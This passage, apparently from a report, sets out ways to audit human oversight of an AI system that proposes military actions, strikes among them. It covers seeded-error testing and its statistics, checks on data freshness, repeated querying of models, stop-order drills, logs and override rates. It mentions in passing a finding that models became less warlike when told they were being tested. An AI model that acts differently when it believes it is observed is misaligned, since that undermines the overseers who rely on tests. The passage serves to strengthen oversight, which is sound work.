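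The map will probably show more weak points than anyone has time to test. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues applied a hospital method for setting priorities to software that plans radiotherapy. Experts scored each possible failure for its severity, its frequency and how hard it was to detect, and multiplied the three scores. Of the seven failures selected for testing, a wrong choice of lymph nodes to treat had the lowest score. When the team planted this error, two of the four doctors missed it. Expert scores are a sensible way to decide the order of tests, but a low score isn't a good reason to skip one.

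The auditor needs the date on which a person last verified each item of data. A date that changes whenever someone copies the record is useless. The maximum acceptable age depends on what the item describes. A launcher's position may be out of date after ten minutes, but a record of how a building is used might be acceptable for a year. The Pentagon's manual requires "data cards", which record where a dataset came from and how people collected it. But a card describes a whole dataset, and the school in Minab was one entry among very many, so the auditor should also check a random sample of entries against recent pictures. Checking 100 entries would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

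To check whether reviewers use independent evidence, an auditor can take 20 recent approvals and trace the AI's proposal and the evidence the reviewer compared it with back to their sources. If the caption on a satellite picture came from the same database as the target's label, the reviewer had only one source.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that an AI reviewer can catch many more errors when it has more access to a good source. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line in the companies' official filings, and all of them when it had nine lookups. The experiment didn't involve people, and official filings are far more reliable than most intelligence about an adversary.

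A second source can also cause false alarms. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five medical physicists to review 20 automatically generated radiotherapy plans. Four of the plans had the wrong margin, the extra tissue treated around a tumour. Some reviewers recreated the margins in a different program, which draws them slightly differently, and flagged many correct plans as wrong. A headquarters should decide beforehand how much disagreement between sources matters. If two sources place a launcher 30 metres apart, both may be close enough when it is in an empty field, but the difference could be fatal if it is beside a warehouse.

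### Review time under pressure

Dividing the available staff time by the number of proposals gives the time reviewers could spend on each, but measuring the time they actually spend requires an exercise. The exercise should use the busiest day in the war plan, because an average peacetime day is a poor guide to a crisis. The auditor should also check how review times vary, since an average of 15 minutes may look adequate even if half the proposals get 29 minutes and the other half get one.

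It helps to run the exercise where people normally work, with the usual distractions. In the study by Nealon and colleagues, one radiation therapist noticed every planted error in a set of scans and said so aloud, but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans anyway. The therapist might have had a perfect score in a quiet test.

The evidence that more time helps is indirect. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which doctors reviewing each other's treatment plans missed 45 per cent of simulated errors. The time they took and when a plan came up in the session were thought to affect the result. The study doesn't establish how much time is enough, but a commander can find out by running the same exercise at several speeds, with seeded errors of similar difficulty each time. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors at 240 proposals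 a day and 60 per cent at 600, the safe limit is below 600.

The Pentagon's manual doesn't fill this gap, because it lists the response time and workload of the system. Software that answers instantly and handles any amount of work would do well on both measures, even if it sent reviewers ten times as much as they could read.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that an auditor places in the system's inputs or outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Their software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and reveals that it was fake as soon as the screener reports it.

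In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons or dummy bombs past the same screeners. Screeners who caught more fake images also did better in the covert tests, which is good evidence that performance on seeded errors reflects how well people catch real ones. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fake images. A headquarters should likewise expect its reviewers to miss a larger share of real errors than of seeded ones.

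Seeding may also make reviewers more alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they look at fewer objects in each picture. Fake threats make targets less rare and give screeners regular feedback. But targets were still uncommon at the airport in the study, where only 2.9 per cent of bags contained a fake threat.

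For the launchers, the auditor should mix several kinds of error:

- An obvious one, such as a yellow box around a milk lorry.
- A subtle one, such as a summary that mentions four night moves when the detections show three.
- A false record that looks correct on the screen, such as a clinic listed as a warehouse.
- An omission, such as a small boat that appears in a patrol's report but not in the summary.

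Omissions are easy to forget and seem especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. The result is most relevant to software that checks other software, such as the functions Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike. Those functions need their own seeded test.

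The auditor should also include sound proposals and count how many the reviewers reject. Court and colleagues found that two of their five physicists never checked the margins and missed all the margin errors. The other three caught every error but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. Without those correct plans, all three would have looked like excellent reviewers.

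When a fake strike proposal is planted to test reviewers, the software must keep it from reaching a drone, whatever the reviewer decides. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of fakes. During a war, replaying old cases is safer than planting fakes. The software also shouldn't tell reviewers that a suspicious proposal is not a test. Airport screeners may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no fake threat, and reviewers could make the same mistake.

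A bad test result can lead a team to improve a screen or drop a useless check. In the radiotherapy tests, doctors first caught six of eight errors in prescription forms. After the team redesigned the form, five new doctors caught ten of ten, but the numbers were so small that chance could explain the improvement. At another approval step, physicists missed the planted error in the final round, yet rated their confidence at four out of five. The team stopped counting that step as a safeguard and required a thorough review by a doctor later on. A headquarters whose final approval catches nothing should likewise stop counting it as a safeguard and require a thorough review at another step.

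### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers miss a share *p* of errors, their chance of catching all *n* seeded errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, their chance of catching all of 299 errors is just under 5 per cent. Catching all of about 300 therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.

| Seeded errors, none missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
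|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For all but the smallest tests, dividing three by the number of errors gives nearly the same answer. A single miss weakens the result considerably. One miss in 50 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 9 per cent, and an auditor who finds one miss needs a test of about 473 errors to show a rate below 1 per cent. Reviewers who miss only one error in 1,000 still have a 26 per cent chance of failing the larger test by missing at least one of its 300 errors.

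Fifty planted errors are enough to expose poor oversight, because reviewers who miss a fifth of all errors will almost certainly miss at least one of the 50. Given the results from airports and hospitals, most headquarters should probably start with 50 and expect to find problems. If planted errors make up 3 per cent of proposals, a test with 50 takes a week and a test with 300 takes six weeks. A commander needs 300 only if she wants to claim that her reviewers almost never miss an error.

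The calculation assumes that the seeds resemble real errors and that catching one doesn't help a reviewer catch the next. If 300 seeds all involved milk lorries, the test would mainly show whether reviewers can recognise a milk lorry. The score also describes the team better than any one member. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake images per screener were enough for a rough ranking, but that decisions about individuals required several hundred. With ten reviewers, 50 seeds leave five for each, far too few to justify punishing or promoting anyone.

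The same arithmetic applies to the sample of database entries in the second step. If none of the 100 sampled entries is out of date, up to 3 per cent of the database still could be, which would be up to 30 buildings on a list of 1,000 targets.

### The same question, asked again

Reviewers who see only one answer can't correct for random variation in a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question several times, shuffling the options, changing which country the model advises, and adding "None of the above". The auditor should count answers by meaning, not by letter, because option B may be a blockade in one run and a telephone call in the next. Shuffling matters more for some models than others. On two-option questions about arms control, Llama chose the second option 65 per cent of the time.

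Asking twenty typical questions five times for each of two countries produces 200 answers, which an officer can sort in under seven hours at two minutes per answer. But five runs will often miss rare advice. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a recommendation that the model gives one time in ten, the auditor has to ask the question 29 times.

Evaluators should test the system exactly as staff use it, including its standing instructions and documents. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, small changes in wording greatly reduced escalation, so results for the model without those instructions and documents may not apply to the system staff use. The prompt shouldn't reveal that it is a test, because Chupilkin found that models became less warlike when told this.

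Jensen and colleagues don't say how much inconsistency is acceptable, so the threshold is a matter of judgement. A cautious rule would be to show the reviewer every case where some runs recommend force and others don't. When the auditor has changed the country, though, different advice isn't always a fault.

### The stop order and the logs

An auditor can test whether anyone can stop the process by having a junior officer with the authority to halt it do so, without warning her colleagues. The auditor then measures the time between her call to stop and the last order sent. If orders go out at two a minute and the halt takes four minutes, eight go out after her call. The headquarters should then work for an hour without the system to test whether it still can.

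According to the Pentagon's manual, testers should support ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. But an officer may still be afraid to use these controls. If she calls three superiors first, her authority is mostly formal. No experiment seems to show how much drills with these controls help in a real crisis.

To test the logs, the auditor gives the records of ten past decisions, including some refusals, to an officer who wasn't there. The officer tries to establish from the records alone what the reviewer saw, which sources he opened, which warnings he dismissed and which version of the model produced the advice. At two hours per decision, this takes 20 hours. A log that contains only names and times of approval will fail quickly. Good logs help investigators after a wrong strike, though they don't prevent one. Without them, the next investigation may have to rely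 on anonymous officials, as the public accounts of Minab do.

### What a low override rate means

The logs also show the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject. A low rate may mean that the proposals need little correction, or that reviewers approve whatever they see. Seeded errors can distinguish between the two.

Suppose two headquarters each review 1,000 real proposals and reject 18, and a later check confirms that all 18 proposals were wrong. Each headquarters also receives 50 deliberately planted errors.

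| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Real proposals rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Seeded errors caught | 45 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Estimated wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Estimated wrong proposals approved | 2 | 82 |

The estimate divides the number of correct rejections by the share of seeded errors caught. At A, reviewers catch 90 per cent, so 18 correct rejections suggest about 20 wrong proposals. At B, they catch 18 per cent, so the same number of correct rejections suggests about 100. The estimate for B is imprecise because it relies on reviewers catching 9 of 50 seeded errors. The true number could plausibly be between about 60 and 210, but even 60 would be alarming. If real errors are harder to catch than seeded ones, as they were at the airport, both headquarters approve more wrong proposals than the table shows.

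A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. The rate may fall after an upgrade because the system makes fewer mistakes or because reviewers check its proposals less carefully. If a commander sets a target for overrides, the problem gets worse, because reviewers can meet the target by rejecting sound proposals.

### The price in speed

The main objection to these measures is that they give up the speed for which armed forces bought the system. While a reviewer is still on the phone to an attaché, a mobile launcher may fire a missile that kills the crew of the warship she is trying to protect. The audit is easier to defend because most of it can take place before a crisis, but consulting independent sources and conducting longer reviews take time during one.

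The usual reply is that reviewers can give more scrutiny to proposals when the stakes are higher or the action is harder to undo. Suppose the headquarters sorts its 240 daily proposals into three groups.

| Proposal | Number a day | Review of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, such as a drone's next search area over open sea | 180 | 2 minutes | 6 hours |
| Costly to undo, such as moving a warship | 50 | 15 minutes | 12.5 hours |
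| Impossible to undo, such as a strike | 10 | 4 staff-hours | 40 hours |

This takes 58.5 staff-hours, slightly less than the 60 needed to give every proposal fifteen minutes. Each strike gets four hours of review instead of fifteen minutes, and three-quarters of the proposals move faster than before. Several people can share the four hours, so a strike need not wait that long. A short checklist may help with the middle group, since *Development and validation of a checklist* cites several studies in which checklists improved error detection.

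Graded review works less well when most proposals are strikes. A hundred strikes a day at four staff-hours each would need 67 reviewers, and a thousand would need 667. The commander would have to find more people, prepare targets earlier, strike fewer of them or accept weaker checks. When a missile is already on its way to the ship, there is no time for any of this, so the rule that the crew follows has to be carefully reviewed in advance.

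Someone also has to sort the proposals. If the system does it, the auditor's map should include that step, because a strike placed in the two-minute group will get only two minutes of review. Stakes can also be hard to judge. A drone flight that looks easy to undo may not be if it crosses the other side's coast. No experiment seems to have tested graded review in a military headquarters, so the case for it rests on expert judgement. A commander could test it by placing a few seeded errors in the wrong group and checking whether anyone moves them.
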